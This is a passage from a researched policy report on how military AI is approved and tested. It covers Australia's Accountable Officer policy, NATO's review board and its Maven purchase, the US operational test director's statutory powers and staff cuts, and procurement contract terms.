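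This last function could eventually give the centre some influence over individual systems. If it created a compulsory checklist, for example, the mine-hunting vehicle might not be able to enter service until the checklist was completed. But the centre's public description does not include the power to decide whether the answers are good enough.

The centre may also have too few people to examine many systems. In 2025, iTnews' *Defence's AI Centre hunts value in 1 billion unstructured documents* reported that the centre had a dozen full-time employees trying to expand the use of AI in military equipment and office work. *Defence's new 'hub and spoke' AI centre*, by How, also describes a small permanent staff. In a "hub and spoke" arrangement, teams elsewhere in the organisation do much of the work, so the centre would depend heavily on what they told it. The centre is also a less independent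 reviewer because it has a duty to accelerate AI adoption.

### What Parliament and the auditors can do

Several outside bodies can question Defence about AI, but the policy does not require any of them to approve a system before it enters service. Senate committees probably have the best chance of influencing a decision in time. They hold public inquiries and question officials about spending at estimates hearings, where a senator could ask about the mine-hunting vehicle before the Navy accepted it, but only if the senator knew it existed. Hellyer and Shoebridge (2026), in *Defence Senate Estimates 2026*, call these hearings a rare chance to obtain information that officials should publish but refuse to.

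The Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade investigates matters that Parliament or a minister refers to it. It can also follow up matters in Defence's annual reports, although many of the decisions they cover will be months old. Its inquiry into the 2022–23 report considered AI and autonomous weapons, and it chose uncrewed systems and AI as a key theme of the next such inquiry.

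The Auditor-General, who independently audits Defence's performance for Parliament, could be more useful for checking whether Accountable Officers do their job. An auditor could compare the vehicle's handover record with its trial results and find out whether the Navy had used it over rock. A critical report might lead Defence to change its procedures or a minister to intervene, but the Auditor-General could not withdraw the vehicle.

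A parliamentary committee and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversee the intelligence agencies. The Inspector-General issued a preliminary inquiry into the agencies' use of AI in 2024. They could examine an AI tool that analyses satellite images for a defence intelligence agency, but would have little reason to examine the Navy's vehicle. The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor reviews whether security laws work properly, rather than whether a particular system is safe.

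### Missing procedures and independent review

A week after the policy's release, The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) welcomed the policy's commitment to legal reviews but found too little detail on implementation, compliance, monitoring, resources and reporting. The article noted that the policy makes testing a key control without explaining how to test military AI. It compared the policy unfavourably with American and British documents that contain plans for putting principles into practice.

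The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, published an imagined case in which software supplied by an ally recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide and does not know whether to apply the ally's standard or Australia's. The author, who writes from experience of such decisions, argues that the policy provides principles but no operational standard, and that the relevant military doctrine is still under review.

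Under the Policy Settings, an Australian official should have accepted the software's risks long before that night. But the handover rules cover information passed between Australian officials, so an ally's engineers have no duty under them to disclose that their software performs badly in snow or over rock. The Australian officer might have to accept risks that nobody in Australia has measured, or refuse a tool that the rest of the coalition is using. The Cove suggests that units flag recommendations when the data's origin is unknown or the model has changed recently. A flag would require better records and could prompt a review afterwards, but it would not stop a strike.

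Joint development could make this problem more common. On 30 May 2026, the defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States chose AI-enabled equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles as the first major project in the technology part of their AUKUS partnership. Deliveries are due from 2027. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns that suppliers may update the AI faster than testers can validate it, and that the three countries certify autonomous systems differently.

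The same article proposes an independent mechanism within the ADF to review high-risk systems before they enter service, and tests that imitate enemy interference. The review would supply the independent check missing from the mine-hunting example, but the reviewer would still need authority to block the handover. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) concentrates on systems already in service. It calls for audits of important decisions made with AI and for points at which a person must review a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

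No direct official reply to these criticisms appears to be public. In the August podcast that Veñegas summarised, Defence's chief data integration officer, Paul Robards, and another senior official said that commanders remain personally accountable. They also said that experimental systems are tested on ranges with physical limits, and that software stays in isolated environments until "rigorous vetting" shows that it is fit for operations. This vetting seems able to keep software out of operations, but the summary does not identify who carries it out or who can overrule a failure.

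In April 2026, the Department of Defence web page on AI governance listed the Policy Settings as its only resource. As of early December, Defence does not appear to have published a detailed instruction for Accountable Officers, although it may have issued one internally. Outside specialists have begun to offer advice. *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a collection edited by Assaad, Dorsey and Renic for the Australian Army Research Centre, covers procurement, testing and legal review, but commanders do not have to follow it.

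### Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark

Two of Australia's best-known uncrewed systems should show whether the policy works. The MQ-28A Ghost Bat, from Boeing Defence Australia, is an aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. It belongs to an acquisition project that runs from 2026 to 2040, with a budget of up to about A$12.3 billion. Ghost Shark, from the American company Anduril, is a very large undersea vehicle. *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* (Turillazzi, 2026) describes it as part of a shift towards underwater systems that need far less constant human control.

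The policy applies to systems in development and use as well as new purchases, so it covers both programmes even though they began before it. Each should therefore have an Accountable Officer who has documented and accepted its risks, even if it has not been handed over since March 2026. Turillazzi describes the programmes without identifying such an officer or mentioning a handover record. Other public records may include this information, but the policy does not require Defence to publish the officer's identity or the handover record.

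Defence is also under pressure to move faster. In *Aligning for advantage*, Davis (2025) criticises it for concentrating on small numbers of complex machines such as these two, and calls for many cheaper ones whose software can be updated within hours. With updates that fast, an officer who accepted Ghost Shark's limitations could be answerable for different software the next day.

A senator could ask at an estimates hearing who each system's Accountable Officer is, when that person accepted its risks, and whether any earlier candidate had declined. Defence could answer without disclosing how far Ghost Shark can travel or what Ghost Bat can detect.

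## NATO's review board and certification standard

The listed functions of NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) do not include approving or refusing an AI system. Its first task was to write, by the end of 2023, a certification standard that NATO's own headquarters and agencies would have to follow. There is no public sign that NATO has issued the standard.

### The alliance and its members

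NATO's own organisation, called the NATO Enterprise in its documents, consists of headquarters, commands and agencies, and buys some of the software they use. One of the commands, Allied Command Operations, leads the alliance's operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. The 32 member states own most of the forces that SHAPE would lead, and buy AI for them under national rules. An American drone in a NATO exercise remains subject to Directive 3000.09, and a British one to JSP 936.

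NATO and its members committed to six principles in the 2021 AI strategy. NATO called these a baseline for members that does not supersede existing national or international obligations. It also promised to conduct "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before any AI deployment of its own.

| Instrument | NATO's own bodies | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Six principles | Committed to them | Committed to them as a baseline; national obligations still apply |
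| Responsible AI toolkits | The board writes these for them | May use them |
| Self-assessments | Project owners must complete them periodically | No requirement |
| Certification standard | Must comply once it exists | May use it |

### What the board can do

When defence ministers agreed to create the board in October 2022, NATO (2022) announced that the board would "govern" the responsible development and use of AI across the NATO Enterprise, but the founding text gives it a more modest role. According to NATO, the board writes toolkits, guides NATO's own projects and helps members exchange good practice. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The nominees at the first meeting included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics specialists. This group is well suited to comparing national rules, but it would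 need outside help to test a targeting program.

The people who run NATO's AI projects must periodically assess whether they are following the principles. The founding text does not specify who checks these assessments or what happens if a project falls short, and it does not require an assessment before a system enters use. Project owners therefore judge whether their own systems are responsible, even though they also want to deliver them on time.

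The certification standard could have more force, since NATO's own bodies must ensure compliance with it "once issued". If it required a certificate before a system could be used, and someone outside the project could withhold that certificate, that person could veto the use of NATO's own systems. But the founding text describes only a "process standard", which usually means a standard for how people do their work. Such a standard might require a team to record the source of its training images and keep its test results, without limiting how often the software may mistake a tractor for a tank.

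The board must also ensure that its products "do not raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. It can still set strict rules, since some barriers are necessary, but an impatient project owner could cite this requirement to oppose them. Pressure to move quickly increased in 2025, when NATO's leaders endorsed a plan for members to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months.

Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, has described the board as setting limits as well as giving guidance, according to Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. But the board's founding text includes no procedure for enforcing a limit on a particular system.

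### A standard due in 2023

The board first met on 7 February 2023 and began work on the standard, which it planned to finish in less than eleven months. NATO wanted the standard to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", especially on governability, traceability and reliability (NATO, 2023). It would include quality controls, cover both AI and data projects, and help both companies and public institutions.

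*Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation on the alliance's AI policies by an adviser at NATO headquarters, listed the creation of the board among the milestones for 2022. It listed no certification standard for 2023 or 2024, although it was given in May 2024, almost five months after the deadline. The list consisted mainly of strategies and plans, so it might have omitted a technical standard even if one existed.

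The revised AI strategy of July 2024 is stronger evidence that the work was unfinished. In it, NATO wrote that it still needed to better understand the organisations that test, accredit and certify AI, to help it develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices" in testing and certification. If NATO had recently finished a certification standard, it would probably have mentioned it here. However, Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that only a summary was public at the time, so the full strategy may have contained more.

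In its 2021 strategy, the alliance wrote only that national test centres "could support" its AI ambitions. In the revised strategy of 2024, it wanted the centres to be able to determine whether an AI application was safe and consistent with the six principles, but it didn't give them a right to be consulted.

A checklist developed with the Pentagon may provide some of the practical help the board promised. In late 2024 Matthew Johnson, who directed responsible AI at the Pentagon, told a conference that his team had worked with NATO on a version of the team's online responsible AI checklist, matched to the alliance's principles and its approach to data and system life cycles. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* reports that this version is not public. A checklist can show a team what it has overlooked, but the team can go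 ahead anyway unless someone requires satisfactory answers.

As of 30 November 2026, NATO's *Innovation and technology* page still described the board as the focal point for responsible AI. The page's timeline of technology policies records the meeting that began work on the standard, but not the standard's completion. The timeline runs to July 2026 and includes items as minor as a pilot catalogue of new products, so NATO seems unlikely to have launched the standard publicly. It may have issued the standard internally or incorporated the work into its toolkit.

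There also appears to be no public record of any system passing or failing certification. Unless an unpublished standard exists, NATO's own bodies do not yet have to comply with one.

### How NATO bought Maven

In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, an AI system made by the American company Palantir, for its own headquarters, which makes the purchase a good test of the board's influence. This decision-support system combines information from satellites, radars and military databases into a picture that officers can search. US forces have used it in combat. The NATO version uses several kinds of AI, including large language models, for intelligence, planning and targeting.

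The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) bought Maven on behalf of Allied Command Operations. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), it completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after the requirement was outlined. The agency called this one of the fastest purchases in NATO's history. When it announced the deal on 14 April, it expected the command to start using Maven within 30 days. The announcement did not include the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

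Rozouvan (2025) reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that members had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition. NATO normally decides by consensus, so one government may have been able to block the purchase. That would be a real veto, though a government could use it over concerns about cost or national industry as easily as over the software's reliability.

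NATO did some of its testing of Maven after buying it. A NATO official told Rozouvan that staff would demonstrate Maven at the alliance's 2025 interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, would not officially test it there alongside other systems. Allied Command Operations first included Maven in one of its own exercises in May 2025. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) reports that in August Colonel Arnel David, director of SHAPE's Task Force Maven, called a later exercise the command's first real test of the technology.

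By then, the centre already described Maven as deployed across Allied Command Operations, which may have been premature. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's joint force command in Norfolk, told Janes (2026) that his headquarters would not begin to receive it until April or May. He said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". A commander can reasonably learn about a tool by using it, but any assessment from early 2025 would have had to predict much of how Maven would be used.

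Maven did need security approval. David's team obtained authority to operate it on NATO's secure network in under six months, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). The NATO Security Accreditation Board later granted it full accreditation for the classified network. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) also dates Maven's full technical operational capability to 22 June 2026. David described the result as "full authorization to operate NATO MSS for everything".

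Like the American officials who authorise software for military networks, the accreditation board could block a system only on security grounds. A program that protected classified information could therefore pass the board's review even if it recommended striking the wrong building.

NATO's public statements on the purchase, the training and the full accreditation do not mention the DARB, a self-assessment or the risk assessment promised in 2021. NCIA stated that Maven allows commanders to use AI "safely and securely", but cited no evidence about the quality of Maven's recommendations. NATO may still have carried out an assessment, since it has no duty to publish one. The founding text requires self-assessments only "periodically", so a project might complete its first one a year after fielding without breaking any rule. The promise in the 2021 strategy is stricter because it applies before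 deployment. NATO could confirm that it kept this promise without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

Even a careful assessment in 2025 would cover only part of what Maven does now. NATO's principle on reliability requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them throughout a system's life. Maven is a platform on which staff build new applications, and it can run AI models from different companies. By mid-2026 it had about 50 applications, and David expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. A tool that drafts exercise scripts carries different risks from one that ranks targets, although both may run on the same platform. A useful certification standard for Maven would have to specify which new applications and models need a fresh assessment.

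Maven lets members limit how NATO uses the data they provide. A government may supply a satellite image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. Staff can then attach a label that keeps the image out of Maven's targeting tools, as Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, explained in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Previously, officers had to remember the condition themselves. The label is an effective form of refusal if NATO staff enter it correctly, but it covers only that image, so officers could still target a building shown in it by using an image from another source.

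### Whether a standard needs a veto

A common standard might influence military AI even if nobody had the power to refuse a system. Members want forces that can fight together, so they would prefer AI that meets the standard. Suppliers want one set of requirements instead of 32, so they would build to it. A system that did not comply would have few buyers. Johnson made a related argument for the Pentagon's toolkits. If allies' approval processes were similar enough, he said, one country might accept another's certification of a model instead of repeating the whole process.

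Members have reasons to want compatible equipment. Breaking Defense cited radios that cannot communicate with foreign models and fuel nozzles that do not fit foreign tanks. After NATO agreed to buy Maven, a SHAPE representative told Rozouvan that the system was already in use in nine member countries.

But members also want control over their own data and suppliers. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces because they worry about depending on an American company. In April the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it, calling it "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to access the national military database. Palantir replied that customers can operate Maven without its staff, and that neither the company nor the US government can switch it off. France has tested a rival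 system, Arcadia, at a NATO exercise, and the Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years.

These disputes don't refute the argument, since members can share a standard without buying the same product. If anything, a standard is more useful when France uses Arcadia and its allies use Maven. However, the desire for compatibility mainly encourages common data formats, which let two programs exchange coordinates accurately even if one of them has mistaken a tractor for a military target.

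Johnson answered that allies will feel safe connecting their systems only if they have confidence in each other's, which would make reliability part of compatibility. This is plausible, but Maven's progress suggests that allies will not necessarily wait for a common certificate. The task force connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year and has also integrated technology from French, German, Finnish and British companies. No public certification standard preceded these connections, though private checks may have.

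The evidence on suppliers is also mixed. Suppliers and their customers do value NATO standards that a system needs to exchange data. David publicised Maven's compliance with two NATO standardisation agreements, 4774 and 4778, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. These agreements cover how to label data by sensitivity and attach the label securely.

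A responsible AI standard would save suppliers work only if members accepted it in place of their own rules. The DARB standard would be voluntary, so a company selling to Britain would still have to satisfy JSP 936 and might see the NATO standard as extra work. Palantir sold Maven to NATO without any public certificate. Smaller companies may care more about connecting to Maven than about getting a certificate from the board. In 2026, 425 applicants competed to develop prototypes for the platform, and NATO's innovation accelerator chose ten.

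If members accepted each other's certificates, they would lose some chances to refuse a bad system, as the American services would under common certification. The receiving country should therefore be able to see the test results and reject a certificate that does not cover how it intends to use the system.

NATO could give a standard more force, without gaining any power over its members, by refusing to connect uncertified AI to its own networks, much as it already requires security accreditation. Its planned marketplace for counter-drone equipment could have a similar effect, because NATO intends it to offer only systems that are "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible". A product that fails the tests should not appear there, though a member could still buy it directly from the manufacturer.

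## Independent testing before fielding

Under American law, a major weapon programme cannot enter full-rate production until it has finished operational testing and the Pentagon's test director has reported to Congress. Even if the director reports that the weapon does not work, the Pentagon can still buy it in quantity.

### Developmental testing, operational testing and assurance

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change a system fairly cheaply. The supplier and the programme office run most of it, to check whether the system meets its technical targets. For the hypothetical drone, they might count how many armoured vehicles the software finds in 10,000 stored images, then fly the drone over a few parked tanks.

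In operational testing, typical soldiers use the system in realistic combat conditions. They would fly the drone while tired, with poor radio links, against an opposing force that hides its vehicles under nets. The National Academies describe operational testing as an independent assessment of the fully integrated system, and perhaps the only one before the system enters service.

Courtney quotes the Pentagon's definition of an "assurance case" as a structured argument, supported by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a specific range of operational contexts. An assurance case for the drone might include the claim that it is reliable in open country, supported by trial results for each season. If the winter results are missing, a reviewer can see the gap without knowing much about neural networks.

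### Why learned software is hard to test

A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. The drone's camera takes far larger images in colour, so testers can try only a tiny sample. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) regard exhaustive testing of AI systems as infeasible. The Pentagon's developmental test office largely agrees in USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, and adds that the methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging.

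The sample also has to be new to the model. Like the British directive, a Pentagon manual requires test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Courtney points out that if the Army labels its images differently from the Navy, Army testers must reformat their data before they can check a Navy model.

Results also depend on the people using the software. Suppose it marks one tractor in fifty as a tank. An operator with one drone and a full minute may catch nearly every mistake, while an operator watching four drones at three in the morning may catch very few. The same software would then be safe to field with only the first operator. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), argues in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) for measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and admits that surveys are often the only way to do it.

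### How many trials are enough

Suppose the army wants to be 95% confident that the drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 encounters. The testers plan a series of independent trials and hope to see no failures. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, each trial would succeed with probability 0.999, and *n* trials in a row would all succeed with probability 0.999^*n*. The testers need enough trials that such a lucky run would happen no more than 5% of the time:

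0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

Testers need 2,995 trials without a failure, which takes 150 days of flying at 20 encounters a day. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers make 100 flights and meet the same 30 vehicles in the same light on each, they will record 3,000 encounters, but if the results within each flight always agree, they effectively have 100 trials. That supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%.

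The formula also assumes that conditions in the war match those in the trials. If only 300 of the 3,000 encounters took place in snow, the winter evidence supports a failure rate below about 1 in 100, ten times the limit the army wanted. To make the original claim for each combination of summer or winter, day or night, and open or wooded country, the testers would need almost 24,000 trials. An enemy will also look for the conditions in which the drone fails, so future encounters won't be the random draw from the tested ones that the formula assumes.

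If the supplier then retrains the model, the count of trials strictly goes back to zero, because the testers have not tried the new version. They may be able to reuse some of the old evidence by showing that the update left most of the drone's behaviour unchanged, but that is a matter of engineering judgement that the formula can't settle.

A computer can run thousands of simulated trials overnight. These help only if simulated snow causes the same software errors as real snow, so somebody has to compare the simulator with live flights. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, DOT&E refused to approve one test plan and one broader master plan because the programmes had not set aside enough resources to validate their simulations. The summary recording these refusals does not name the programmes.

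### What the test director can refuse

The director's powers come from the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. For a major defence acquisition programme, they work in this order:

1. Operational testing cannot begin until the director approves the test plan in writing, including its funding.
2. The director decides how many examples of the system the Pentagon must buy for the tests.
3. Afterwards, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat.
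4. The report goes to the secretary of defense, two under secretaries and the defence committees in Congress. The secretary can attach comments, but the committees must receive exactly the same report.
5. The Pentagon cannot make a final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until the committees have the report.

The law gives the director considerable independence from the officials who buy weapons. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director can take concerns to the secretary without anyone's permission. The supplier's staff may help conduct the operational tests only in support roles that they would also perform in combat. The president can remove the director, but must give Congress the reasons.

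The director therefore has something close to a veto over the test plan. Operational testing cannot begin without an approved plan, and a major weapon programme cannot enter full-rate production without that testing. The monthly Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the requirement because it is statutory.

The director has no veto over the weapon itself. Suppose the drone were part of a major programme and failed its winter trials. The director would report that it was not effective in snow. Once the committees received the report, the programme would have met the legal condition for a production decision, and the secretary could approve full production the next day. The report has influence because officials would have to defend the decision to legislators who had read it and who control the money.

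The law also limits production more than use. If the Pentagon decides to put a system into operational use before the final production decision, the director must report "as soon as practicable" afterwards, so soldiers may be using the system before the report exists. This matters a good deal for AI because, while a factory that builds ten missiles a month can equip only a few units, the Pentagon can copy a program onto every suitable computer it owns without full-rate production.

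### Rapid and software routes

Many AI systems never become major defence acquisition programmes. Some cost too little to qualify. Others use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, or the Software Acquisition Pathway, a route for software that is delivered in a basic version and then updated frequently. Pentagon rules do not treat programmes on the software pathway as major ones, whatever they cost.

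Title 10 still allows the director to oversee some of these programmes by designating them as major, and DOT&E manages its own oversight list. The list's criteria include strong interest from Congress and whether a weapon provides a critical capability, so a cheap targeting programme could qualify. But as of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, feared that the services could use the faster route to avoid operational tests.

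Programmes outside the director's oversight still have to test. The software pathway requires a test strategy, and the services have their own test agencies. To see how well the pathway's rules would guide an AI programme, Lugo and Davis invented one and took it through the planning documents alongside an ordinary software project. They found good guidance on modular design and cybersecurity, but weak or no guidance on training data, when to retrain a model and how to manage gradual loss of performance. A programme manager could complete the required documents without deciding when the system would need more trials.

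### The order to shrink the office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, as reported in *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. He also ended its contractor support. Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant work, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

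The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The table combines GAO's figures with DOT&E's counts of its own work and the number of filled posts from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

| Measure | Before the order | After the order |
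|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 in June 2025; 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Individual test plans approved | 65 in fiscal year 2024 | 87 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Reports published | 47 in fiscal year 2024 | 43 in fiscal year 2025 |

The old staff probably did most of the work in fiscal year 2025, because almost eight months of the year had passed before Hegseth signed the order. The last two rows are therefore weak evidence that the office can do as much with far fewer people. The figures for 2026 will be a fairer test.

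The fall in DOT&E's published oversight list from 251 programmes to 152 is also ambiguous, because DOT&E removed some programmes that had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others that it decided no longer needed oversight. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025), which uses the list, reports that DOT&E stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new rifle.

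The better evidence of harm comes from the action officers. They told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know, and that gaps had opened in electronic warfare. When the contractor support stopped, they lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly with two-star generals, so action officers now have less senior backing when they tell a general that a test plan is inadequate.

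GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it found no confirmed case of this happening. Such a case would be hard to find because an undocumented fault leaves auditors little to examine.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected from the start, calling the order "reckless and damaging". Congress then used the defence act for 2026 to require the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Democrats argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. A separate report to Congress on the effects of the reorganisation was overdue in May 2026.

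The Pentagon's case is stronger on when to test than on how many testers it needs. In its annual report, DOT&E proposed combining the contractor's, developers' and operational tests so that testers find faults while they are still cheap to fix. In December 2025, GAO had also recommended that test policies involve testers earlier. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations but had carried out none by August, according to the senators' office. But involving testers early requires staff, and combined testing makes DOT&E rely more on the contractor's data, which needs particularly careful checking for a trained model.

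DOT&E's latest results suggest that testing often comes too late. It published 28 evaluations of individual systems in fiscal year 2025, and in ten of them early testing or early fielding had not produced enough data for a full assessment. It could assess the effectiveness of 11 systems and judged only four effective. Over the previous nine years, it judged 89 of 167 effective, or 53%. With only 11 systems in the latest group, the drop could easily be chance, but DOT&E did not judge many systems effective in either period.

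### The removal of the public reports

By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, reports that the director, Amy Henninger, ordered 25 years of them moved to a network that requires a military access card. She was concerned that other countries could use AI to infer American vulnerabilities from the reports.

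This worry is reasonable for future reports, because software can now quickly combine thousands of harmless-looking details, but it is a weaker reason to hide old reports that anyone could have downloaded. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's site on 17 August, but unlinked, and published its own copies.

Congress should still receive the reports, and the law requires an unclassified version that needs no special handling. But the director's influence over a finished weapon depends on officials having to answer for the report's findings. With fewer readers outside government, a legislator who misses a bad finding is less likely to hear about it from a journalist or a retired engineer.

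### Whether the CDAO can bind a programme

The CDAO published a framework for testing AI and more detailed test guidance in 2024. Lugo and Davis class both as supplemental, below the Pentagon's formal instructions on buying and testing. A programme manager who ignores the guidance may face awkward questions from reviewers, but the guidance does not require the CDAO's sign-off. The rule on independent test data has more force because it is in a departmental manual.

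Congress may have created a stronger standard. According to Courtney, the defence act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. If the secretary made the framework compulsory and gave someone the power to withhold approval from models that fell short, the Pentagon would have an approval step designed for AI. Without that power, the framework would only add to existing guidance.

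In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025), a former Army officer and defence official, argues that AI programmes can pass most major reviews without meaningful input from the people who will use them. He proposes that the CDAO hold back programmes that operators do not trust, and that Congress require an assessment of operators' trust before production or deployment.

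Some of his criteria are easy to test, such as whether the software works over a weak connection and whether it fails gracefully. Operators' trust is a less reliable measure. Soldiers who have flown the drone all summer may trust it completely, and will then believe it when it mistakenly marks a tractor in the snow. Operators should have a say in whether a tool is usable, but someone still has to count its errors.

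### Test bodies in Britain and Australia

Neither Britain nor Australia appears to have a test director whose independence is protected by statute, or whose report must reach Parliament before full production. In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, an agency of the Ministry of Defence, does some of the testing, and the company QinetiQ runs many of the ranges under a long-term contract. Both can be independent of a drone's supplier, but the ministry that wants the drone owns the laboratory and pays QinetiQ.

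On paper, a bad test result can have more effect in Britain than in the United States. JSP 936 forbids the ministry to adopt AI with an intolerable level of risk, so an approver who accepted that the drone's winter results showed such a risk would have to refuse it. An American secretary could proceed despite the same results. But the British approver also decides what level of risk is tolerable, and no independent director sends the results to Parliament.

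Australia's armed services have their own test units. A tester who objected to the mine-hunting vehicle would have to persuade the Accountable Officer, because the AI policy does not give testers a separate right to stop the handover.

In both countries, aviation regulators have strong powers to refuse approval. Britain's Military Aviation Authority and Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority certify new types of military aircraft, and can withhold a certificate if they are not satisfied that a type is safe to fly. Lighter rules apply to small drones. The regulators assess airworthiness, so an aircraft could meet their standards and still misidentify a vehicle. Their existence shows that a defence ministry can tolerate an internal regulator with the power to refuse, at least where everyone agrees that crashes are unacceptable.

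### Findings that changed a purchase

It is hard to find a public case in which test results for machine-learning software changed an American decision to field it. Two related cases show how test findings can influence decisions.

The Remote Minehunting System was a semi-autonomous vehicle that towed a sonar just below the surface to look for mines. In August 2015 the test director, Michael Gilmore, warned in a memo that the vehicle was still too unreliable after years of development. The Navy postponed its production decision and ordered a review, and in early 2016 it stopped buying the vehicle. Gilmore had no power to cancel the programme, but his findings reached senators and Pentagon leaders before the decision.

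The second case is the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a set of goggles that Microsoft built to show soldiers maps, thermal images and other data over their normal view. In an operational test in 2022, soldiers suffered headaches, eyestrain and nausea. More than 80% of those who felt ill did so within three hours, according to a DOT&E summary that reached the press that October. In December, Congress refused the Army $400 million to buy up to 6,900 more sets and provided $40 million to develop a better version. By then the Army had begun accepting a first batch of 5,000.

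In both cases the tester supplied the evidence and someone who controlled the money used it. The faults were also easy to understand. A legislator needs no training in statistics to see the problem with goggles that make soldiers sick, but might struggle to judge whether one wrong vehicle in 1,000 is too many, or whether the trials support that figure.

Outsiders have even less information about the Maven Smart System, the best-known American military AI system. All US combatant commands now use it, and it helped forces strike thousands of targets early in the war with Iran, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2025 has no chapter on Maven, or on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's drone wingmen. Both may still have been tested, since the report has far fewer programme chapters than the 173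 systems on the oversight list, and other testers may have results that are not public. But the report gives no independent figure for how often Maven's targeting tools are wrong, and in September 2026 the Pentagon was extending the system to supply chains and budgets.

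## Contract terms, removed barriers and the supplier's refusal

An army can refuse to pay for a drone that fails a test required by its contract, even if no law or directive gives anyone a veto over it. A supplier can also use a contract to limit what the army does with its product. In 2026 a dispute over two such limits led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, from its supply chain.

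### How a contract turns a principle into a duty

The principle that military AI should be reliable does not oblige a supplier to do anything in particular. A contract clause can, if it sets out what the supplier must deliver, how testers will check it and what happens if the supplier falls short. Goussac and Boulanin want armed forces to write "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite bids. For the hypothetical drone, the terms might look like this:

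| Type of term | Possible clause | If the supplier falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Testable requirement | The software mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, including in snow | The supplier must correct it at its own cost |
| Access to data and models | Army testers may inspect the training images and run the model on their own computers | The army can withhold payment |
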